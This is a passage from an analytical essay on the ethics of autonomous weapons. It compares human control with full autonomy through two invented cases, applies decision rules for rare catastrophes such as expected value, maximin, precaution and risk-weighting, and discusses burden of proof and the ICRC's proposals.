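### The dangers of not having the weapon

Refusing to use autonomous weapons can also end in disaster. A country that keeps people in charge might lose a war, and perhaps its independence, to an enemy whose machines react much faster. Like a massacre by a malfunctioning swarm, this is a tail risk that nobody can estimate well. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' "Terminators" made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre accepts that a state whose survival is at stake may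 reasonably take bigger risks with its weapons than a more secure state.

Refusing to use fully autonomous weapons has more ordinary drawbacks too. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs approval may have to give up its attack. If the army keeps its operators close enough for the link to work, the enemy can shoot at them. And if Arkin is right about some missions, refusing to use the machines will also lead to civilian deaths. He says there may then be a moral duty to use them.

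These drawbacks are real, but not all of them are reasons for full autonomy. More than 30 countries have supervised defences like the ship's gun with an automatic mode, and their crews can physically switch them off. Scharre thinks armies could usually keep some human control even when communications are jammed, since jam-resistant radios work over short distances and operators could sit in vehicles behind the drones. He also describes a compromise he calls "fail-dangerous", in which a drone that loses contact attacks only targets a person has already approved, but may use limited force to defend itself.

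An army also does not always need the same weapon as its enemy. A town facing a swarm of drones that hunts people needs a weapon that shoots down drones, and that weapon does not have to choose which people to kill. The argument from defeat is therefore strongest for fast defensive weapons aimed at machines, and weak for Case B.

### Faster and easier wars

Opponents reply that adopting the weapons for safety can make everyone less safe. Two rivals may both prefer to keep people in control, as long as the other does the same. But each fears being slower, so they keep automating in response to each other, and both end up with less time to think and no lasting advantage. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre calls this an arms race in speed and admits that he does not know how anyone would limit the speed of war.

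He thinks this outcome is decades away, and says that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control. He also rejects the idea that the United States and China are in an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. But armies can race for speed without an enormous budget, since they can remove an approval step by changing the software.

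Another objection is that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. Voters may tolerate an attack that puts none of their own soldiers at risk. In a hypothetical example, if autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each operation but led a government to launch three times as many operations, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Comparing error rates per attack would not show this increase. Scharre gives the example of the Gatling gun, an early machine gun. Its inventor hoped it would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers an army needed, but it helped make war deadlier.

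This objection applies to anything that protects soldiers, including armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and few people think armies should expose their soldiers to danger just to make politicians hesitate. Full autonomy raises a further concern mainly because it removes the need for pilots, which would let a government fight on a larger scale or for longer. How much this would affect decisions about going to war is uncertain, and one story about a machine gun is not enough evidence to resolve the question.

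### Sharing the work

Many of the promised benefits do not require removing the person. Scharre distinguishes three jobs that people do when they use a weapon: operating it, judging whether the attack is right, and stopping it if something goes wrong. A machine can take over the first job without taking over the other two.

The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, divides the work between a computer and an operator. The computer tracks incoming rounds and automatically marks off areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. The operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button. The computer is better at tracking aircraft, while the operator can react to something the designers did not expect.

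Machines can also greatly speed up human decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people, using the Maven Smart System to find targets, performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did during the Iraq war. That makes it harder to claim that only full autonomy is fast enough, though people who must approve more targets per hour may check each one less carefully.

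Scharre's favourite comparison, with chess, is weaker now than in 2016, when he could point to teams of people and computers that played better than either alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play, and Scharre had already noted that people added nothing in very fast games. Human partners could become less valuable in war too, as target recognition improves. But chess has fixed rules and no hidden pieces, and players don't have to decide whether winning is worth the deaths of bystanders.

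The British army officer Kathleen McKendrick thinks people must keep making that last judgement. Her World Economic Forum article *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018) argues that automation under effective human control can help armies obey the law. But the law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and she does not believe a machine can weigh the two. McKendrick does not support full autonomy, but she also opposes a ban, partly because she thinks existing law already rules out unpredictable machines that would make this judgement alone.

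### What to compare in the two cases

A fair comparison sets the autonomous weapon against the best alternative the army could really use, on the same mission and against the same enemy. It counts deliberate crimes as well as mistakes, and rare disasters as well as ordinary errors. For the two invented cases, the main alternatives are these:

| Alternative | What it could improve | What it could make worse |
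|---|---|---|
| Case A: munitions that send a picture for approval | An operator could recognise a ferry or a friendly ship | The enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link |
| Case A: aircraft with crews and HARM missiles | The crew could choose each radar and stop after one mistake | The enemy could shoot the crew down |
| Case A: no attack | The navy would hit no neutral ship | Enemy radars could go on guiding missiles towards the fleet |
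| Case B: the same drones with trained operators | Operators could halt a shared fault and question doubtful targets | Jamming could stop the attack, and hurried operators could approve mistakes |
| Case B: soldiers on foot | Soldiers could accept a surrender or talk to the shopkeeper | Some would die, and frightened or angry ones could kill civilians |
| Case B: no attack | The army would kill no townspeople | The armed people could go on killing residents, if that is what they are doing |

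In Case A, a person who saw only the radar signal would add very little, because the software can probably classify it at least as well. The useful comparison is with a munition that also has a camera and a working link. If the enemy can reliably jam that link and the sea is empty of other ships, full autonomy may well be the best available option. Even Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted areas is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

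The swarm in Case B does worse. An army could make it look good by comparing it with shelling the town, but would have to explain why it could not use the same drones with operators. Jamming might rule that out, but the army should still compare the swarm with waiting or sending soldiers, and account for the chance that a thousand drones fail together.

Both comparisons leave out what happens after the attack. If Case A goes well, the navy may buy more munitions and train fewer people to identify ships, until it no longer has a good human alternative. It may extend the search area from open sea to a coast, and then add trucks to the list of targets. Other countries may copy the weapon and use it less carefully. Arkin lists both the gradual widening of missions and the spread of the weapons among the objections to his proposal.

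None of this is bound to happen. Navies have used homing torpedoes and automatic defensive guns for decades without adapting them to hunt people in towns. But those weapons are expensive and mostly tied to ships, while small drones are cheap and their software is easy to copy. A navy that wants Case A should therefore count some of this later risk against it, but less if other countries will build such weapons anyway. It could also keep training crews to find and identify ships without the munitions, so that it remains able to give them up.

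## Decision rules for unlikely disasters

An army that compares its options fairly may find that one is better on most days and another is safer on the worst day. To choose between them, it needs a rule for weighing an unlikely disaster against ordinary deaths. Philosophers, lawyers and safety regulators have proposed several such rules.

One version of Case B (the drone swarm in a town) is enough to compare them. The army can send the swarm, or it can use the same drones with operators who approve each strike. Assume, in favour of autonomy, that hurried operators make more mistakes than the software does. All the figures are invented:

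- With human approval, each mission wrongly kills 20 people.
- With full autonomy, each mission wrongly kills 10 people, and there is also a chance *p* of a disaster that kills *D* more.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the 20 and the 10 never vary and that human approval never leads to disaster. Neither assumption is realistic, and dropping the second creates problems for several of the rules.

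### Expected value

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. For autonomy these are

10 + *p* × *D*

If the disaster is a shared fault that kills 1,000 people, and *p* is 1 in 10,000, the expected total is 10.1 deaths, compared with 20 under human approval, so the army should send the swarm. The same holds whenever *p* is below 1 in 100.

Now suppose that the disaster is a war that kills a million people. With the same *p*, autonomy costs 110 expected deaths and the army should keep its operators. The two options are equally bad when

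*p* = 10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

Expected value is most convincing when an army faces the same choice many times. Over 1,000 missions the swarm would wrongly kill about 10,000 fewer people, and one shared-fault disaster would cancel only a tenth of that gain. A government that kept its operators to avoid such a disaster would let thousands more people die than the disaster would have killed.

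The main objection to the rule is that it requires a figure for *p*. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 clean, realistic missions would exclude a chance above 1 in 100, so the army could conceivably justify its decision about the shared fault. To exclude a chance of war above 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 clean missions. These would take 82 years at ten a day, and no test could include the foreign government whose reaction would decide whether a war began, so the army would have to guess *p* for the larger disaster.

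The rule also treats a million deaths in one war as a million times as bad as one death. Anyone who disagrees can replace deaths with utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is, and score the destruction of a whole society as worse than the deaths alone. But the army would still need to know *p*.

### Precaution and the worst case

People who distrust such estimates often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protecting against serious harm before anyone has shown that it is likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

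The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) accepts that this is sensible, even though it attacks stronger versions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further and argues that precaution is a general principle of international law, which obliges states to act against the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. It acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. The weak version only rules out uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, so an army that accepts it still has to choose between the swarm and the operators.

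Under maximin, the army chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 20 deaths with human approval and 1,010 with autonomy, so the army keeps its operators. It would have to do the same if *p* were one in a trillion, or if the swarm normally killed nobody by mistake. This insensitivity is the main objection to maximin. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, considers the rule unreasonable because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome and none on making the better outcomes good.

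The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted version in 2006, adapting conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. Gardiner would use maximin only if

- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities,
- they care little about anything they could gain beyond the worst outcome that maximin guarantees,
- the other options have outcomes they cannot accept, and
- the threats they are considering are realistic.

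In the war version of Case B, the first and third conditions hold, and the fourth arguably does. The second does not, because autonomy saves ten lives per mission, and the army could hardly tell the townspeople that it cares little about those lives. If the operators were nearly as accurate as the software, so that 11 people died per mission with human approval instead of 20, the army would give up much less by being careful. Gardiner's conditions make maximin reasonable by limiting it to cases where precaution sacrifices little, but people least need a rule in those cases.

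*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't match people's intuitions even about the environment, and that the precautionary practices used in navigation match them better. These practices are too varied to rank as weaker or stronger. For example, one captain may slow down in fog while another posts a second lookout. Both are careful, but neither follows maximin, which would require staying in port.

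In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators facing such risks might do best to identify the worst possible outcomes and choose the policy that eliminates the worst of them. For other risks, he wants them to pay close attention to costs and benefits. So if engineers can set an upper limit on the chance of a shared fault, the army should weigh the deaths on each side. If the danger is a war and nobody can estimate its chance, the army should keep its operators.

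Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking special care with catastrophic risks. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a huge loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, though it sounds negligible. Second, politicians put off precautions when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. Third, some risks have probabilities that nobody knows, and these differ from known risks. Only this third reason supports a different decision rule, since the first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on it promptly.

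It is hard to say when that rule applies. Somebody has to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and an outcome just over the line then calls for a very different policy from one just under it. Engineers also rarely know nothing at all about a probability. If they believe the chance of war is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, autonomy causes between 11 and 1,010 expected deaths per mission, and it is unclear whether that range counts as knowing the probability. Case B combines large benefits with a catastrophic outcome of unknown probability, and Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes Sunstein's admission that some of the hardest cases are of this kind.

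### The argument from ruin

A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such a loss "ruin" and argue that no society should risk it.

The first argument is about repetition. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable once, but it will seem just as reasonable the next time, and small chances add up. On this view, we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

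The second part concerns the size of the harm. Ruin is permanent, so they treat the harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any chance above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore consider it pointless to weigh harms against benefits.

Taleb and colleagues apply this only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, such as human extinction, and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. Read and Burnham explain in *Risky Business* that the worst that can happen to somebody crossing a road is to be run over. That is very bad but limited, so it is no reason never to cross.

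To tell whether harm can spread, an analyst has to look at how the parts of a system are connected. Connections make very large losses possible, as with the umbrella fault in the swarm. Taleb and colleagues point out that banks' decades of stability before 2008 misled people who relied on that record, because the banks had become more dependent on one another. They think an analyst can recognise such a danger without knowing exactly what will start it. For judging weapons, this is the most useful part of the argument, because engineers can see that 1,000 drones share the same software, or that two countries' drones respond to each other, before anyone has found a fault.

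But neither version of the disaster in Case B is clearly ruin. A shared fault could kill 1,000 people, and the harm would largely end there. A war that killed a million would be far worse, but countries have recovered from such wars. Taleb and colleagues consider even the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. To use their argument against the swarm, a critic would have to show how events in the town could plausibly lead to something like a nuclear war. Taleb and colleagues sometimes speak of risks to "a significant segment" of society, which might include a town or a country. But if most people survive, the harm is no longer infinite and the second part of their argument fails.

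The first part also has a gap, because repeating a risk makes ruin nearly certain only if the chance does not fall fast enough. If an army ran a 1 in 100 chance of ruin in the first year and halved it every year afterwards, the total chance would never exceed 2 percent. Few armies could promise to reduce the risk that quickly.

Parrott Lab, a crop science group at the University of Georgia, raises a more basic objection. It complains that the paper, whose main example is genetically modified crops, relies on formulas with little relevance to biology and ignores biological constraints. Whether or not that is fair, the mathematics shows only what follows if ruin is possible, and someone who knows about crops or drones still has to establish that it is.

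### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak's own rule lies between expected value and maximin. She illustrates it with a student who can train as a lawyer or as a musician. Success has a utility of 1 in law and 10 in music, and failure in either has a utility of 0. The chance of success is 99 percent in law and 10 percent in music, so the expected utility is 0.99 for law and 1 for music. On the standard theory, the student should therefore choose music. Buchak thinks it is also reasonable to choose law, because the student has only one life and may prefer to avoid the risk.

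Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, makes room for this attitude. When there are two possible outcomes, it takes the value of the worse one and adds part of the improvement that the better one would bring:

value = worse + *r*(chance of the better) × (better − worse)

The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r* leaves the chance unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might square the chance, so that *r*(*p*) = *p*². Law is then worth 0.99², or about 0.98, and music only 0.1² × 10, or 0.1.

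In Case B, the better outcome of autonomy is ten deaths, and its chance is 1 − *p*. Squaring that chance gives

weighted deaths = 10 + [1 − (1 − *p*)²] × *D* ≈ 10 + 2*p* × *D*

The disaster now counts about twice as much. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the shared fault raises the harm counted against autonomy to 10.2, and the army still sends the swarm. The war raises it to 210, so the army does not send the swarm. The break-even chance of war falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200,000, and the army would need about 600,000 missions without a disaster to rule out a chance that high.

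The rule's main advantage is that it gives every outcome some weight. A cautious army that follows it will give up some lives to avoid a disaster, but not an unlimited number. Buchak also argues that when we choose for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late.

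In the case of the shared fault, this argument favors the swarm if the townspeople consider only their own survival. Each of them will either live or die, so however cautious they are, they should prefer the option that gives them the smaller chance of dying. That option is the swarm, which kills 10.1 of them on average instead of 20. Giving the massacre extra weight needs another justification, such as what it would do to the town as a community. The war is different because most of its victims would live elsewhere. They gain nothing from the swarm's accuracy and have not agreed to the risk, so they have a strong complaint against an army that puts their lives at risk.

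Buchak speculates that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. One function near that limit, *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, gives a rare disaster about two and a half times its usual weight, which lowers the break-even chance of war to 1 in 250,000. An estimate of the chance of war could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so with functions like this one, the army's attitude to risk matters much less than its uncertainty about that chance. A function with a different shape could give the rarest outcomes much more weight and still fall within Buchak's rough limit.

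In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) separates these two grounds for caution into risk-avoidance, as in her own rule, and ambiguity-aversion, deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. An ambiguity-averse army that knew only that the chance of war was between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 would act as if the chance were near 1 in 1,000 and keep its operators. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that matter. She may be right, but in Case B the uncertainty about *p* affects the answer far more than risk-avoidance does.

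### A civil limit on large accidents

Safety regulators sometimes set a limit on risk instead of weighing costs and benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, proposed a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The risk of such an accident from a single major industrial activity is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

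With *p* at 1 in 10,000, an army that flew two missions a year would be at this limit for the shared fault, and a third mission would exceed it. Larger accidents call for a stricter limit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of hazardous sites and has since withdrawn, assumed that the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. On that assumption, an accident that kills 1,000 people is intolerable above 1 in 100,000 per year, so even one mission a year would carry ten times the permitted risk.

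A limit has the advantage that people can debate it in public before anyone has a particular project to defend. But HSE does not treat this one as a rigid benchmark. It says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. When HSE later estimated the risk around some 1,400 British sites, about 50 were over the limit. According to the withdrawn guidance for inspectors, HSE also did not enforce reductions in purely "societal" risks, meaning risks of many deaths at once rather than high risks to particular individuals.

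The limit may not transfer to war. HSE itself notes that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war. Braun and colleagues add that civil engineers try to reduce all harm, but a weapon that did no harm would have no purpose. They also point out that a town without air defences remains exposed to air attack. A government that closes a chemical plant, by contrast, can usually buy the chemicals elsewhere.

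Another British limit transfers badly to this case. HSE suggests that no member of the public should bear a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year for the wider good of society. If the town has 20,000 people, a single mission with human approval gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongful death, and the swarm gives each of them about a 1 in 2,000 chance. Both risks exceed the limit, so it cannot help the army choose between the two options, though it might be a fair reason not to attack the town at all.

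Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI should meet established safety thresholds. They recall that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr and others developed modern risk analysis during the Cold War, when the United States kept its safety limits despite being in a real arms race. They want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is tolerable and engineers only to measure it. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

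As this last point shows, comparing 10 deaths with 20 is not enough, because it leaves out the disaster. But if the army would otherwise use operators who kill 20 people by mistake, those deaths have to count too. A limit is best used as a second test. The weapon should do better than the alternative, and the chance of a very large accident should also be below a level set by somebody outside the army.

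With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the rules give these answers for Case B:

| Rule | A shared fault kills 1,000 | A war kills a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Send the swarm (10.1 against 20) | Keep the operators (110 against 20) |
| Maximin | Keep the operators | Keep the operators |
| Anti-Catastrophe Principle | Weigh costs and benefits, if the estimate of *p* is sound | Keep the operators, if nobody can really estimate *p* |
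| Argument from ruin | No answer, because the harm is local | No answer, unless the war could end in ruin |
| Risk-weighted utility with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Send the swarm (10.2 against 20) | Keep the operators (210 against 20) |
| HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths | At most two missions a year | At most two missions a year, and far fewer if the limit falls as deaths rise |

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

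Anyone who wants to stop the swarm can justify it with an expected value calculation by imagining a worse disaster. If the attack might lead to a war that kills all eight billion people on Earth, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 800 million, and counting future generations lowers it further. No test could show that the chance is smaller than that. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause astronomical harm unless someone hands over his wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the harm is large enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value.

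Treating a disaster as infinitely harmful makes the problem worse, because any chance of it above zero then makes the expected harm infinite. If a human operator's mistake could also start a ruinous war, autonomous and human-operated weapons both have infinite expected harm. The army then cannot rank them, even if one is a million times more likely than the other to start such a war.

Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that an ordinary one will end all life. This is a good answer for natural events with a long record, but it does not help with a new weapon, which has none.

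Governments have reasoned this way about security. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, describes Vice-President Dick Cheney's "1% doctrine", under which a 1 percent chance of a truly unacceptable catastrophe should be treated as a certainty. That multiplies the weight of the disaster by 100, whereas squaring the probability in Buchak's rule only doubles it. Sunstein noticed that Cheney applied the doctrine to terrorism but not to climate change. When a rule magnifies a fear this much, the important decision is which fear to apply it to, and the doctrine includes no method for choosing.

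### When precaution forbids everything

The opposite failure occurs when both options could end in disaster. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls strong versions of the principle "literally paralyzing" because they forbid strict regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sending the swarm might cause a massacre or a war, but an army that insists on operators might lose a war because the enemy jams their radios. A rule that forbids any option that could cause serious harm would therefore forbid both.

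Maximin avoids paralysis but is hardly better. Suppose that keeping the operators also carries a small chance, *q*, of a defeat that kills a million more people. The worst outcome of human approval is now 1,000,020 deaths, and the worst outcome of autonomy is 1,000,010. Maximin therefore switches to favouring the swarm, over a difference of ten deaths in about a million, even if defeat is extremely unlikely and the accidental war is not.

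Expected value copes better. Autonomy costs fewer expected deaths if

*p* − *q* < 1 in 100,000

The army only needs to know how much more likely one disaster is than the other. If it has no idea which is more likely, the two may roughly cancel out, and the choice then depends on the ordinary deaths. But it should not be too quick to assume they cancel out, because it may know a good deal about how each disaster would happen. In Case B, for example, the argument from defeat is weak.

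Sunstein thinks people fail to notice the paralysis because cognitive biases make them overlook some possible outcomes. Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, objects to this argument and proposes a repair. One difficulty is that officials who add up costs and benefits have biases too, and can leave out the same outcomes. A procurement office that wants the swarm may calculate in detail the danger of jamming but forget the umbrella fault.

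Read and Burnham answer the related complaint that precaution only ever stops things. They say it can also require action, such as new research or a switch to a safer technology. In Case B, it might lead the army to develop better jam-resistant radios. Developing a third option is often the best response because it may avoid both disasters, but sometimes the army will have to choose before the radios are ready.

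### Remedies

One way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating a decision is to ignore any danger below some cut-off. If the cut-off applies to each mission, it is easy to evade. An army that ignores any chance of war below 1 in 100,000 could fly 10,000 missions, each just under the cut-off, and so ignore a total chance of nearly 10 percent. Applying the cut-off to the whole programme solves this problem, but the army then has to show that the total chance is small enough, which testing cannot do.

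A minimum standard of plausibility is more useful because it does not require a number. Under this standard, a disaster counts only if somebody can describe how it would happen, with evidence for each step. The umbrella fault passes because there is evidence for each step, from the misread image to the shared software. A claim that the drones might attack a city 500 kilometres away fails if they lack the range. Escalation to war is harder to judge. One machine's action can trigger another's, but governments would have to make many further decisions before a million people died.

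The same standard should apply to arguments for the opposite outcome. One person may argue that the swarm could start a war, and another that it would deter one. If both arguments are equally well supported, neither should decide the matter. If only one has evidence for each step, it should count for more. This also answers Pascal's mugger, who offers no evidence and whose threat is no more plausible than a threat to do the same harm to anyone who pays.

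The standard would have missed some real failures. Before the F-22s crossed the date line, nobody could have described how the crossing would shut down their computers. The army should therefore also consider features that would make an unknown fault disastrous, such as shared software or having no way to stop an attack. Taleb and colleagues' advice to look at connections is sound here, even for someone who rejects their use of infinities.

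The other common proposal is to ban irreversible steps. Taken literally, this cannot work in war, because every death is irreversible and people die whether or not autonomous weapons are used. Sunstein (2006) proposes a more practical version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option", the ability to prevent it later. An army can do this by keeping the power to stop its autonomous weapons.

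Suppose that it adds a recall link to the swarm. The enemy can use the link to disrupt some attacks, so ordinary wrongful deaths rise from 10 to 12 per mission. In return, the army can stop nine in ten of the failures that would have led to war. The expected deaths are

12 + (*p* / 10) × 1,000,000

This is below 20 as long as *p*, the chance of such a failure without the link, is less than 1 in 12,500. With the link, the army can tolerate a chance eight times as high as before, but loses two more lives per mission. This does not require a more accurate estimate of *p*, but someone has to check that the link would work when needed. While the link works, a person can intervene in time, so the swarm is no longer fully autonomous.

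The army can keep other options open by buying few drones at first, letting its permission to use them expire after a year, and continuing to train operators. Some steps would still be very hard to reverse. For example, if the army has sold the design to ten other countries, it can ground only its own swarm after a disaster.

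## Who must prove what, and where states and companies have drawn the line

It is nearly impossible for an army to prove that its drone swarm will never start a war, or for critics to prove that it will. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence or lose the argument. The army can deploy the drones only if that burden falls on its critics.

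The standard of proof also matters. An army needs a hundred times as many missions without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 as to show one below 1 in 100. Critics who get the army to accept the burden of proof may still lose the argument if the standard is low.

### Dividing the burden

The Polish philosopher Maciek Zając opposes a universal ban on autonomous weapons. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, divides the burden according to the type of argument:

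- Opponents of a ban have to show that a weapon can comply with the law of war. For a particular model this burden is heavy, because the model must pass tests that realistically reproduce the place and manner of its use.
- Opponents of a ban also have to answer the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. This burden is light, because one convincing counterexample is enough.
- Supporters of a ban have the burden for every other objection, such as the danger to peace between states, the spread of the weapons to terrorists, or the dignity of the victims.

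Zając treats objections based on the law of war differently from the others, because that law is already a compromise between military needs and humanity. An army that breaks it and pleads military need is counting that need twice. The other objections don't already account for military needs, so they have to be weighed against national defence. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking them to accept a serious risk. He concludes that whoever asks this of them needs reasons as widely accepted as the right to self-defence, and must be willing to judge other weapons by the same standard.

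His counterexample is an unmanned fighter that attacks aircraft in a zone closed to civilian traffic. Only military aircraft should be there, and a crew in modern long-range air combat has no practical way to surrender except by bailing out. As long as the fighter stays in the zone and attacks only aircraft, he sees no reason to expect a breach of the law.

Civilians can still enter an area closed to civilian traffic. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Zając can reply that a commander could take precautions against this, and that his argument needs only one case in which an autonomous weapon could comply with the law. That seems right, since it is very hard to believe that every such weapon must break the law in every setting.

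His division works less well for unlikely disasters. An army does not usually break the law of war when its weapon shoots down its own side's aircraft, or when its drone starts a larger war by destroying a genuine enemy radar during a clash. So critics would have to prove that these disasters are likely enough to matter, although the army and the manufacturer have the software, test results and accident reports. It would be fairer for critics to show that the disaster is plausible, and for the army then to produce its test results or admit that it has none.

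Who must prove what also depends on how useful the weapons are. Zając accepts that the value of particular designs is speculative, but he assumes a large military advantage, partly because the debate would be pointless without one. His argument puts a heavy burden on critics only if giving up the weapon would mean losing such an advantage, so the weapon's supporters should first show that it would. They could probably do this in Case A (the anti-radar munitions at sea) if the enemy can jam every radio link. In Case B (the drone swarm in a town), they would have to show an advantage over the same drones with operators.

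Zając thinks the critics have not yet met their burden of proof. He takes the danger to nuclear stability most seriously, but points out that only some autonomous weapons threaten nuclear forces, so this danger does not justify banning them all. He also argues that a ban would not stop terrorists, since terrorism is already illegal, and he sees no causal link between the advanced weapons of law-abiding states and the crude machines that terrorists might build. His argument about terrorists is too hasty, because software is easy to copy and a treaty could restrict sales as well as use.

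He has least patience with arguments from arbitrariness, fairness and dignity. But few moral arguments could succeed if they had to start from premises that everybody accepts. States have sometimes required less proof. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and so without a long record of victims. The comparison is imperfect because a blinding laser does its damage when it works as intended, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a malfunction. The ban is a better precedent for objections that would apply even to an autonomous weapon that never malfunctioned than for fears of an accident.

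Under Zając's rule, the army in Case B would have to show, before using the swarm, that its drones can tell a militiaman from a policeman or an armed shopkeeper in conditions like those in the town. Until it does, critics don't have to prove anything else. Campaigners would also stop the attack, but Zając would let the army go on developing and testing the drones. In Case A, the navy could conceivably pass the tests, and its critics would then have to show some other danger, such as escalation after a hit on a neutral frigate.

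### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

A government that benefits from delay can ask for more evidence indefinitely. An essay in Duck of Minerva describes how states do this in the talks on autonomous weapons. Some insisted on an agreed definition before any negotiation. Others defined autonomy so strictly that no existing weapon qualified, which let them treat the problem as remote. Opponents of a ban also asked for more research, arguing that better technology might make the weapons lawful.

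A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate a binding agreement, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. In September 2026 the states agreed on a description of the weapons, which the United States said had "long eluded us", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Two months later the United States still opposed a binding treaty.

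So the missing definition was not the only obstacle. The Americans may still have been sincere in 2023, since they also had other reasons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States argues that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions. The United States also claims there that state practice "demonstrates" that appropriate autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. On Zając's division, the first argument is fair against a ban on every autonomous weapon, but the second is a claim about performance, which the United States would have to support with tests of particular weapons.

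Campaigners also use uncertainty. The essay on Duck of Minerva says they cited a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a sign that killer robots had arrived, although it remained unclear whether the drone had attacked autonomously. They also moved from predicting accidents to arguing that killing people by algorithm is wrong in itself, a claim that does not depend on predictions.

One way to tell whether a government is being cautious or just delaying is to ask what finding would change its position, who will look for it, and by what date. If the government cannot name such a finding, more research is unlikely to help.

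### The Red Cross and the two-tier approach

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has the best-known version of the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

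The ICRC's proposed prohibition is broader than the UN Secretary-General's, which would not cover a weapon that can comply with the law. The ICRC would rule out any autonomous weapon that is unpredictable and any that targets people, however accurately.

The ICRC would limit the remaining weapons' targets, the area and length of their use, and the number of attacks. It would also keep them away from civilians and require a person to supervise them and be able to step in. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the expert talks, recommends restricting them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. That would exclude a bridge or a fuel depot that becomes a lawful target because an army is using it, as well as the propane tanks that a Russian drone probably attacked in Zaporizhzhia.

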